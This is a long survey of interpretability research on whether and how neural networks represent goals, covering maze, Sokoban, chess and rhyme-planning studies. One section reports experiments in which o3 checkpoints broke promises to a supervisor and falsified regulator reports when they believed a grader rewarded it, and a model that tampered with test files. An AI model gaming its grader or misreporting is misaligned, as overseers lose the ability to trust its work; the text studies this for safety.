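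This verdict seems too strict for an internal objective. The thermostat passes the goal-swap test, since changing its target from 20 to 18 degrees makes it keep the room at 18. It has a criterion for choosing actions but no information about how those actions work, which in Heyes and Dickinson's terms is something like desire without belief. Some trained networks may do better, because a network with fixed weights can still adapt to reversed controls if it can detect the reversal from its inputs and has learned how to respond.

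Kenton and colleagues' method also faces a technical objection. It divides the variables in a causal model into ordinary ones, such as the mouse's position, and mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one version. The paper also describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. The objection applies to the algorithm more than to the underlying idea, because an experimenter can make the ice in a simulated maze more slippery and see what the mouse does without first drawing up a causal model.

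### Changing beliefs to find out what a goal is about

If a mouse changes course on learning that the cheese has moved, but not on learning that the water has moved, it is probably after cheese. Researchers can therefore test for a goal by changing beliefs, which is useful when nobody knows how to edit the goal itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the idea to language models. During training, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

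The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the study, gives an example in which a user asks a model for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. But capable models often recognize such a setup as a test and do what they think the tester wants, so the researchers instead used training to give their models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and transcripts of company meetings, about what different parties prefer. The documents never described how an AI model behaves, so the models could not simply copy a behavior from them.

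They made two versions of each model. For example, one learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If f is the use of single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, leadership does not) − rate of f (leadership wants f, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. A general tendency to use single quotation marks raises both rates and cancels out, so the design resembles devaluing each of a rat's two foods in turn.

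The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes. In early experiments, they described the wishes of only one party, and the method could not tell which party a model had learned to please. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

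To check the improved method, they trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party in every case. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers blame that model's training rather than the method, partly because the original model already favored the grader. They also tested a model that had learned to tamper with test files after Redwood Research rewarded it for passing tests by any means. It favored the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training.

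The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps would probably have grown too.

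The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
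| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

This is strong evidence that the late copy's honesty in these tasks depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. It is also evidence about the goal's content, since "what the grader rewards" predicts the late copy's behavior much better than "what the leadership wants". The test does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also compares only the parties the researchers chose, and some other influence could be stronger than any of them. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, although the researchers found no sign that this explains the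 trend.

The experiment does not locate a representation of the goal, even though the definition of reward-seeking requires the model to represent its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite separate evidence from Anthropic that its model Claude Fable 5 has such a representation. Steering against it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This weakened the representation of the grader, but to swap the goal, researchers would need to replace "what the grader rewards" with, say, "what the user wants" inside the model and see whether it then followed the user in cases where the two differ.

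### Flies or black dots

All these tests assume that researchers can say what g and g′ are, which can be hard. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that where black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at black dots catches as many flies as one that snaps at flies. Natural selection therefore cannot favor one aim over the other, and it is unclear what the frog is snapping at.

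Unusual cases can separate particular candidates. Here is what a frog would do if it were aiming at flies, at black dots or at things that smell like flies:

| Case | Flies | Black dots | Things that smell like flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fly | Snaps | Snaps | Snaps |
| Odorless black bead | Ignores | Snaps | Ignores |
| White bead that smells like a fly | Ignores | Ignores | Snaps |

Repeating the test with an ordinary fly doesn't help. The two beads together distinguish all three candidates, but only if the frog can tell a bead from a fly. A frog that aims at flies might mistake the black bead for a fly and snap at it. To check, one could let the frog catch several beads first and see whether it learns to ignore them. If nothing inside the frog ever distinguishes beads from flies, there seems little reason to insist that it wants only one of them.

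No finite number of tests will eliminate every candidate but one. For any untested situation, researchers can define a content that matches "flies" everywhere except there, and the frog's past behavior will fit both equally well. If there are 30 possible situations and researchers have tested 12, then 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns of snapping and ignoring still fit the results. Each further test halves that number, but real frogs and networks face too many situations to test them all. Even testing every situation would not distinguish contents that apply to the same things in all of them. For example, no test could show whether a system looks for polygons with three sides or polygons with three angles.

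Looking inside can rule out some of the stranger candidate goals. A frog cannot aim at "flies on weekdays and dots at weekends" if nothing in its brain keeps track of the day. But editing a state is not enough to identify the goal, because researchers still have to decide what the new state stands for. In the earlier example, the 90 successes would not have shown whether the state meant water or blue things. Similarly, if researchers copy the state for g′ from runs where a mouse pursued yellow cheese, it could mean "cheese" or "yellow thing". To test this, they might add 40 junctions where white cheese and a yellow block lie behind different exits. If the edited mouse goes to the block 31 times and to the cheese 5 times, they should change the label to "yellow thing", even if the original swap looked perfect.

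### How precise a goal has to be

Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, draw the more radical conclusion that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has a perfectly definite inner goal. In their view, "the physical world has no room for goals with precise contents", and real representations are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behavior. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which doesn't require picking out one content from infinitely many.

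One can accept that there are no perfectly precise contents and still find coarser ones useful. Nobody has to choose between flies and black dots to predict that the frog will snap at the next fly in its pond, since both candidates predict it. Researchers can therefore list the reasonably simple contents that fit the evidence, and make confident predictions only where those contents agree. Where they disagree, the disagreement shows which test to run next. (How finely to describe a goal is also at issue in Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to looking for goals inside networks.)

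The same approach works for o3. The promise-breaking experiment leaves open whether "the grader" means a set of unit tests, a reward model or anyone who might be checking, but it still supports "what the grader rewards" over "what the leadership wants" for the late copy. A goal reductionist could accept this result as a pattern in behavior, so it does not refute Belrose and Pope's general view. But it counts against their reassurance that a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. Two contents can imply the same behavior throughout training but different behavior when a model works without a grader, or with one that makes mistakes.

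The precision needed therefore depends on where the system will be used. Someone who feeds the frog in its own pond can ignore the difference between flies and black dots until they move it to a tank full of drifting black beads.

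## Use in selecting actions

A mouse may change course if researchers edit either its goal or its record of where the cheese is, so the change does not show which one they edited. To distinguish the two, the fourth criterion requires the network to use a goal representation as a standard for choosing among actions. Information about the world also affects the choice, but not as the standard.

### Standards and information

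Suppose a network chooses the action a with the highest value of

V_g(outcome(a, m))

where m is its information about the world, outcome(a, m) is what it predicts the action will lead to, and V_g ranks those outcomes by the standard g. Changing m changes what the network expects each action to lead to. Changing g leaves those expectations alone and changes which of them the network prefers. Few networks will contain parts that match this formula neatly, but it says what to look for.

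In a thermostat, the target and the temperature reading are hard to tell apart by their effects on its actions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 21 turns on the air conditioning. It would heat the room instead if the target were raised to 24, or if a faulty thermometer read 4 degrees too low. The room would end up at about 24 degrees either way, because the thermostat responds only to the difference between the target and the reading. They differ in that the reading normally changes with the room's temperature, while the target stays fixed.

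A chess engine's standard for choosing moves is distinct from its information about the board, because the engine applies the same standard to many predicted positions. If a programmer reversed the evaluation function, the engine would use the same search to find losing moves. If the programmer instead gave it the wrong square for a rook, the engine would still search for winning moves, but from the wrong position. The evaluation function is partly information, since it estimates who is winning, but it also serves as a standard because the engine picks the moves that score highest.

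A learned bundle of heuristics may or may not contain a standard. A mouse might, for example, have ten rules of the form "if the target is down this corridor, turn into it". If all ten rules use one shared signal for the target, researchers can redirect them all by changing that signal from cheese to gem. If each rule has its own cheese detector, researchers would have to edit all ten detectors, and editing only three would make the mouse chase gems in some corridors and cheese in others. Before any edits, both mice select actions by a criterion that leads to cheese, which is all that Colognese and Jose's definition requires, but only the mouse with the shared signal has a single state that could meet the fourth criterion.

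The experiments in *High-level interpretability* show why Colognese and Jose called their own conditions too weak to separate objectives from world knowledge. They trained probes on a network that reliably goes to cheese, using about 1,500 images of mazes that contained both cheese and a red gem. In the middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese much better than the gem, which they located about as poorly as probes on a network with random weights did. This fits the idea that the network tracks the object it pursues. But the probes also did well on the mouse's own location, which is not its goal. Such probes also can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to know where the cheese is.

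A footnote to the same post suggests that the standard is more likely to lie in an agent's information about what cheese is than in the cheese's coordinates. An agent that walks to some cheese mostly uses the cheese's location, but it also needs information about what cheese is, because that determines which object's location it follows.

### The two-by-two test

To separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the believed locations, researchers could use a network that pursues either cheese or a gem depending on a cue, such as the color of the floor. Suppose the mouse is at a junction with cheese on the left and a gem on the right, and the cue is for cheese. Without changing the maze, researchers can patch in the goal from a run with the gem cue, the believed locations from a run with the objects swapped, or both.

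| Represented goal | Believed locations | Exit the mouse should take |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Cheese left, gem right | Left |
| Gem | Cheese left, gem right | Right |
| Cheese | Gem left, cheese right | Right |
| Gem | Gem left, cheese right | Left |

Swapping either the goal or the sides reverses the action, and swapping both restores it. Let g be 1 if the goal is the cheese and −1 if it is the gem, and let m be 1 if the mouse has the cheese on the left and −1 if on the right. If 1 means "go left" and −1 means "go right", the action is g × m, so two changes of sign cancel out.

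The last row is the most informative because it helps distinguish a goal from a copied command. An edit might reverse the action just by copying in a command such as "go right" from the other run. Two such edits would push the mouse right even more strongly, whereas a mouse that combines a goal with a belief goes back to the left.

Here are some results that researchers might get, as the percentage of runs in which the mouse goes left:

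| No edit | Goal swapped | Locations swapped | Both swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 7 | 9 | 91 | The network combines a goal with separate information about locations |
| 96 | 95 | 8 | 9 | The network doesn't use the supposed goal state, and its pursuit of cheese may be fixed in the weights |
| 96 | 6 | 94 | 7 | The supposed goal state carries a direction, and the network doesn't rely on the edited record of locations |
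| 96 | 8 | 9 | 4 | Both edits carry the command "go right" |
| 96 | 51 | 8 | 50 | Swapping the goal breaks the mechanism that chooses an exit |

Researchers can spot stray commands more easily if they take the gem goal from runs in which the gem was on the left as often as on the right. Unlike a goal, a command would then send the mouse left in half the runs.

Since g × m equals m × g, even a perfect result shows only that two states combine to fix the action, not which of them is the goal. Direction of fit can settle this, since only the belief should change when researchers move the real objects. Researchers can also watch what the mouse does when it reaches the right-hand exit and finds a gem. After the location swap, it should turn back if it is still seeking cheese. After the goal swap, it should stop because it has found what it was looking for.

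With only two exits, seeking the gem also looks the same as avoiding the cheese. A third, empty exit would help distinguish them, because a mouse that avoids cheese should sometimes take that exit, while a mouse that seeks the gem should not. The test also needs a network that keeps track of both objects. The cheese network that Colognese and Jose probed barely represents where the gem is, so the location swap may have nothing to exchange.

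### Plans in Sokoban

Studies of planning come closest to showing that a network uses a standard to select actions, but they have mostly found plans. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, while a goal is a standard that makes some plans better than others. The plan can change while the goal stays the same, as when a driver takes a different route to the same destination.

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its actions would do. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

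One set of probes was trained to read, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another set read the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Together, the readings traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the network first planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps at the start gave it more time to compute and made its plans more accurate.

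A test of whether the plans affected the agent's actions used 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Edits to the activations marked the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used vectors from probes with random weights.

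| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so the successful edits changed how the agent pursued its goal without changing the goal. This is strong evidence of a plan, and it implies that something else in the network kept directing the boxes toward the targets.

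In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that matches the squares of the board. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high activation on a square means roughly "a box or the agent here will move in this channel's direction". Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5 percent, while erasing an equal number of randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent. In a test on 10,000 situations, editing the path channels for box movement made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen 86.3 percent of the time.

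The researchers could also trace how the weights build a plan. Some weights activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. After the researchers removed the connections between the competing channels in one level, both routes stayed active.

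That competition is a fairly literal form of action selection, and the researchers compare the activations to a value function, which scores how good each action is in each situation. The activations don't quite match the score used in training, because the agent lost 0.1 points of reward for each step, but the activations do not weaken as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because it connects to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths. So nothing in the activations represents "shorter is better", much as nothing in Dennett's chess program represented getting the queen out early.

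Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The planning is clear enough, and the network also has a goal, but the goal is mainly in the weights that start paths at target squares. A few channels mark where the targets are. If researchers changed those channels to mark an empty square as a target and the network pushed a box onto it, the network would be acting on a false belief about where the targets are. To give it a new goal, they would probably have to change the weights, for instance so that paths started from another kind of square.

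### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed evidence of this kind from a strong chess program. They studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network, which proposes a move in a single pass, without the full engine's search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not.

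"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela Chess Zero plans beyond its next move. If it does, it should store information about the move it would make after that one. The experiment replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with activations from slightly altered boards. Replacing those on the square where the later move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average drop was 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50 to 37 percent. A probe predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random weights.

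These results show that the network represents a line of play and uses it. They don't show that it chooses between lines, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported that the network has information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gave evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. This is closer to evidence of selection, but it doesn't establish what criterion the network would use to select.

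Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that winning is an incomplete description of the goal a game-playing network uses to choose its moves. They read off the move the network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at some earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the network's final output was a different one. Most of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move.

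The look-ahead was still working. In puzzles where patching had confirmed look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still ranked the winning move first, cutting a single connection that carries information about the later move displaced the winning move from first place 29.9 percent of the time. The network's preference had changed, with later layers giving more weight to safety, such as reducing the opponent's threats. When steered to give less weight to those threats, the network found the winning move in 71.7 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

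The network's second output, the value head, predicts who will win. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's preferred move, but this rating did not decide the network's move. In the full engine, the search does use these predictions to choose between moves, and given enough time it recovers the forgotten solutions. The value head's output therefore meets the fourth criterion for the full engine but not for the network on its own, where it is only a prediction.

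This is also the closest these studies come to separating the roles inside one network. Cutting the connection removes information about what a move leads to, while steering seems to change which results the network favors. Combining the two interventions would be a useful version of the two-by-two test. If these labels are right, steering should recover far fewer puzzles after the connection is cut, because favoring sacrifices helps little when the network can't tell which sacrifice works. There is some reason to doubt the labels, since steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than correct excessive caution.

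The chess network therefore has a plan, in the sense that it represents a line of play, and several competing preferences that determine its move, but nobody has shown that it has a single goal.

### Rhyme planning in language models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suppressed Claude's "rabbit" feature in the carrot poem. Claude then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of comparing the hunger to a starving rabbit. The whole line changed to suit its new ending. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", Claude ended the line with "green".

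Maar and colleagues divide this kind of planning into forward planning, which creates a representation of a later word, and backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines for each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single word or line break. Without steering, one model continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

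The researchers also removed the first line and the last word, then asked each model to complete the remaining text. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

Other researchers use stricter criteria and find less planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. By that standard, models writing couplets often choose a rhyme in advance but seldom plan far ahead.

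In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began, in the larger models they tested. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme, in up to 63 percent of cases. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, so they took the rhyme from that word. In Gemma, five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90 percent of the effect.

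Steering may change a model's information rather than its goal. To write a rhyme, a model needs a standard, "rhyme with the first line", and a piece of information, "the first line ended in '-ing'". An edit at the word "wing" may make the model treat the line as if it had ended in "light". The model then writes a different ending because its information is false, just as a mouse with a false belief takes the wrong exit.

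The two-by-two test could settle this. An experimenter gives a model two lines, ending in "light" and "sing", and asks for a third that rhymes with the first. Patching in the instruction to rhyme with the second line should change the ending to "-ing", and so should swapping the model's record of how the two lines ended. Making both edits should return the ending to "-ight".

Inserting "green" gives better evidence of a target than most of the rhyme steering does, because no belief about the sound of "grab it" would make "green" a suitable ending. The planned word in Claude is probably both a goal and part of a plan. It is the goal of its own line, because the other words lead up to it, and it is also a means of making the couplet rhyme. Its feature becomes inactive once the line is under way.

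### The hospital planner

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a hospital planner with an explicit inner standard. A language model proposes N plans, and the planner picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope say that "minimize the odds of a malpractice suit" need not be a good description of what the planner does.

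The language model's proposals matter as well as the scoring. Suppose the language model proposes an ordinary operation 90 percent of the time, an operation with extra checks 9 percent of the time, and cleaning the operating room without ever operating 1 percent of the time. The classifier estimates the probability of a lawsuit at 3, 1 and 0.1 percent, respectively. If the planner draws N proposals and picks the one with the lowest estimate, it picks cleaning whenever at least one proposal is a cleaning plan, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

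| Plans considered (N) | Ordinary operation | Extra checks | Cleaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The standard is the same in every row, but it is not enough on its own to predict that the planner with N = 20 will stop operating. Belrose and Pope compare the standard to a Bayesian update, which adjusts the language model's existing tendencies without replacing them. The comparison is good for small N. A planner chooses a plan that the language model proposes with probability p at most Np of the time, so if the model proposes blackmail once in a billion plans, a planner that looks at 1,000 plans will choose blackmail at most once in a million decisions. But the table also shows that the comparison becomes less useful as N grows, until the classifier almost entirely determines which plan the planner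 chooses.

On plans that fool the classifier, the paper argues that there is no reason for a classifier trained on past hospital plans to give its best score to "hack into the server" when another mention of checking procedures would score better. That seems right for this classifier. It implies that the planner's standard was always something like "resembles past plans that brought no lawsuit" rather than "few lawsuits". Describing the standard correctly, as the third criterion requires, would have made the odd plans predictable. The paper's example is also less clear than it suggests, because a hospital that never operates will not face many suits over botched operations. Patients might sue over the refusal to treat them, but the planner would still have avoided the kind of suit it learned about.

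The argument's weakest step is generalizing from this planner to inner objectives. Belrose and Pope acknowledge in a footnote that a real inner optimizer is unlikely to sample N plans at random and pick one. They reply that any other method would still select for high scores from an internal classifier, and that the method's biases would only pull behavior further from the objective. But biases can also pull behavior toward the objective. The Sokoban network's search is biased toward starting paths at targets and erasing blocked ones, which helps the boxes reach the targets.

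What the standard scores also matters. The hospital's classifier scores the text of a plan, so a plan can do well by containing the right phrases. A chess engine scores the positions its moves would produce, so the way a move is described doesn't affect its score. Chess engines do exploit errors in their evaluation functions, but more search generally makes them win more often. If a hospital planner simulated what would happen to its patients and scored the results, mentioning cleaning would be less likely to raise a plan's score, and the search might well find effective but unintended ways to avoid lawsuits.

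The best reply to Belrose and Pope is that the classifier is the planner's standard whenever N is large enough for the choice to matter, even though the planner may not pursue low legal risk by every available means. They rightly object that calling an internal part an "objective" invites people to assume that the planner does. A state that meets the fourth criterion helps a system choose among the actions it considers, but researchers have to study the system's proposals to find out whether it ever considers blackmail.

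The planner also shows that use comes in degrees. If researchers replaced the classifier with one that prefers the fastest operation, almost every decision would change with N = 1,000, but none would change with N = 1, because there is only one plan to choose from. So besides reporting that a network contains a standard, researchers should measure how often the action changes when they replace the standard and keep the options fixed, and how often it changes when they replace the options and keep the standard.

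## A maze-solving network tested against the four criteria

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study, comes closest to applying all four criteria to a single trained network. The network guides a mouse through mazes, sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to an empty corner. The researchers weren't working from a list of criteria, but they predicted the network's choices, looked for the internal states behind them, and edited those states in several ways.

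### The network and its two destinations

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to see what happens when an object and a place coincide during training. Hubinger came up with the idea for such a navigation task in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on a maze game. For the nth network, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right n × n squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the fifth network.

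The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so their activations roughly keep the layout of the maze. It receives a picture of the whole maze, has no memory of earlier steps, and assigns a probability to each of five actions (four directions and staying put). Training ran for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, and each episode ended with a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two squares.

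When researchers later put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse went to it in some mazes, headed for the top-right corner in others, and reached neither in a few. This split is surprising because going to the corner was not enough in training, where the cheese could be on any open square of a 5 × 5 region and the mouse had to find it. A commenter made this point under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the forum post that first described the work, and concluded that training had not simply selected a goal that maximized reward.

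The choice between cheese and corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4 percent of mazes it had not been fitted to, making about 38 percent fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

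The three distances were the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line between those two points. The longer each one was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Removing the first distance lowered accuracy to 75.9 percent, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze from the forum post, the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it would not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

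The effect of the third distance, how close the cheese looks, is surprising. Walls can make a nearby square hard to reach, so an efficient mouse would respond to the number of steps to the cheese rather than how close it looks. The team concluded that visual closeness itself activates the pursuit of cheese, though they were less sure of this than of the effect of steps.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

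A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in total. In channel 55, the positive values are located where the cheese is and move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues looked through the other channels and found ten more that do this.

If these eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, this replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square 11 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry a little other information.

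In a second, less favorable comparison, the team patched either the eleven channels or eleven random ones in 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels are sensitive to where the cheese was, as the hypothesis predicts. But patching them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should have done almost nothing, and it did more than patching random channels. The team thought the result was weaker than it should have been if the hypothesis were entirely right. This may be partly because they had probably picked channels with a large influence on behavior in general, and partly because an average over every square hides a big change at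 the one fork that matters.

### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and let the network finish its computation. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. To measure how well this worked, they took the shortest path from the start to a chosen square and computed

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

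where pᵢ is the probability that the network takes the right action at step i, and t is the number of steps. Taking the root stops long paths from scoring low merely for being long.

In mazes 13 squares wide, with the real cheese removed, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all open squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path 1.3 percent of the time. At 0.695 per step, the figure would be 2.6 percent.

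Some squares were much harder to steer the mouse to than others. The edits raised the score at every distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner, but scores were lower for targets farther from that path. In a comment under the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14 percent of the time.

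Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues took this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. That is likely, but the comparison does not prove it, because one large number in a grid is a crude imitation of what real cheese produces there. A fairer comparison would patch all eleven channels with activations from a maze that has cheese on the target square. If real cheese still worked better, the difference would have to come from somewhere else in the network.

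The channels also differ somewhat in their effects. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. Setting channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened cheese-seeking, with no other visible effect.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the whole layer at once. With the mouse at the start, they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get the "cheese vector". In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behavior incoherent, so the vector had a more specific effect than disrupting the network.

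Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, suggested that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, while adding it only supplies information the network already has. Two other findings fit this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position, and subtracting the vector usually made the mouse behave just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the picture. There were exceptions, so "hides the cheese" is a good but incomplete description of what subtraction does.

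Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, found a second vector that draws the mouse to the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when it could get closer to the true corner of the maze. So Turner opened a path to that corner, ran the network with and without the path, and took the difference. Adding this top-right vector sent the mouse to the corner in mazes where it had been stopping short. The vector often worked in other mazes too, and researchers could combine it with the cheese vector to get both effects. At 20 times the normal strength, it made the mouse's behavior nonsensical.

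Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Mini and colleagues suppose that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector ought to lower it. Alternatively, the vector may carry the information that there is an open path to the corner. Subtracting it in a maze without such a path would then change nothing, just as adding the cheese vector changes nothing when the cheese is already visible. One could test this by subtracting the vector in a maze that has such a path, which should weaken the corner's pull.

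Top-right vectors from small mazes also sometimes failed to transfer to a larger one, leading the mouse competently to the middle instead of the corner. This suggests that the vectors may have stood for a particular place in the picture rather than the corner of whatever maze the mouse was in.

### Probes on related networks

In *High-level interpretability*, Colognese and Jose compared two of Langosco's other networks and a third with random weights. One was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, and it reliably finds cheese. Another was trained with cheese only in the corner square, and it goes to the corner and ignores cheese. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese more accurately in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two.

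The probes beat chance even in the random network, because its layers pass along a distorted copy of the picture. Given the later correction about what probes measure, the cheese-seeking network's higher scores mean only that the cheese's location is easier to extract from it. This suggests that training favored keeping the location, but does not show what the network does with it.

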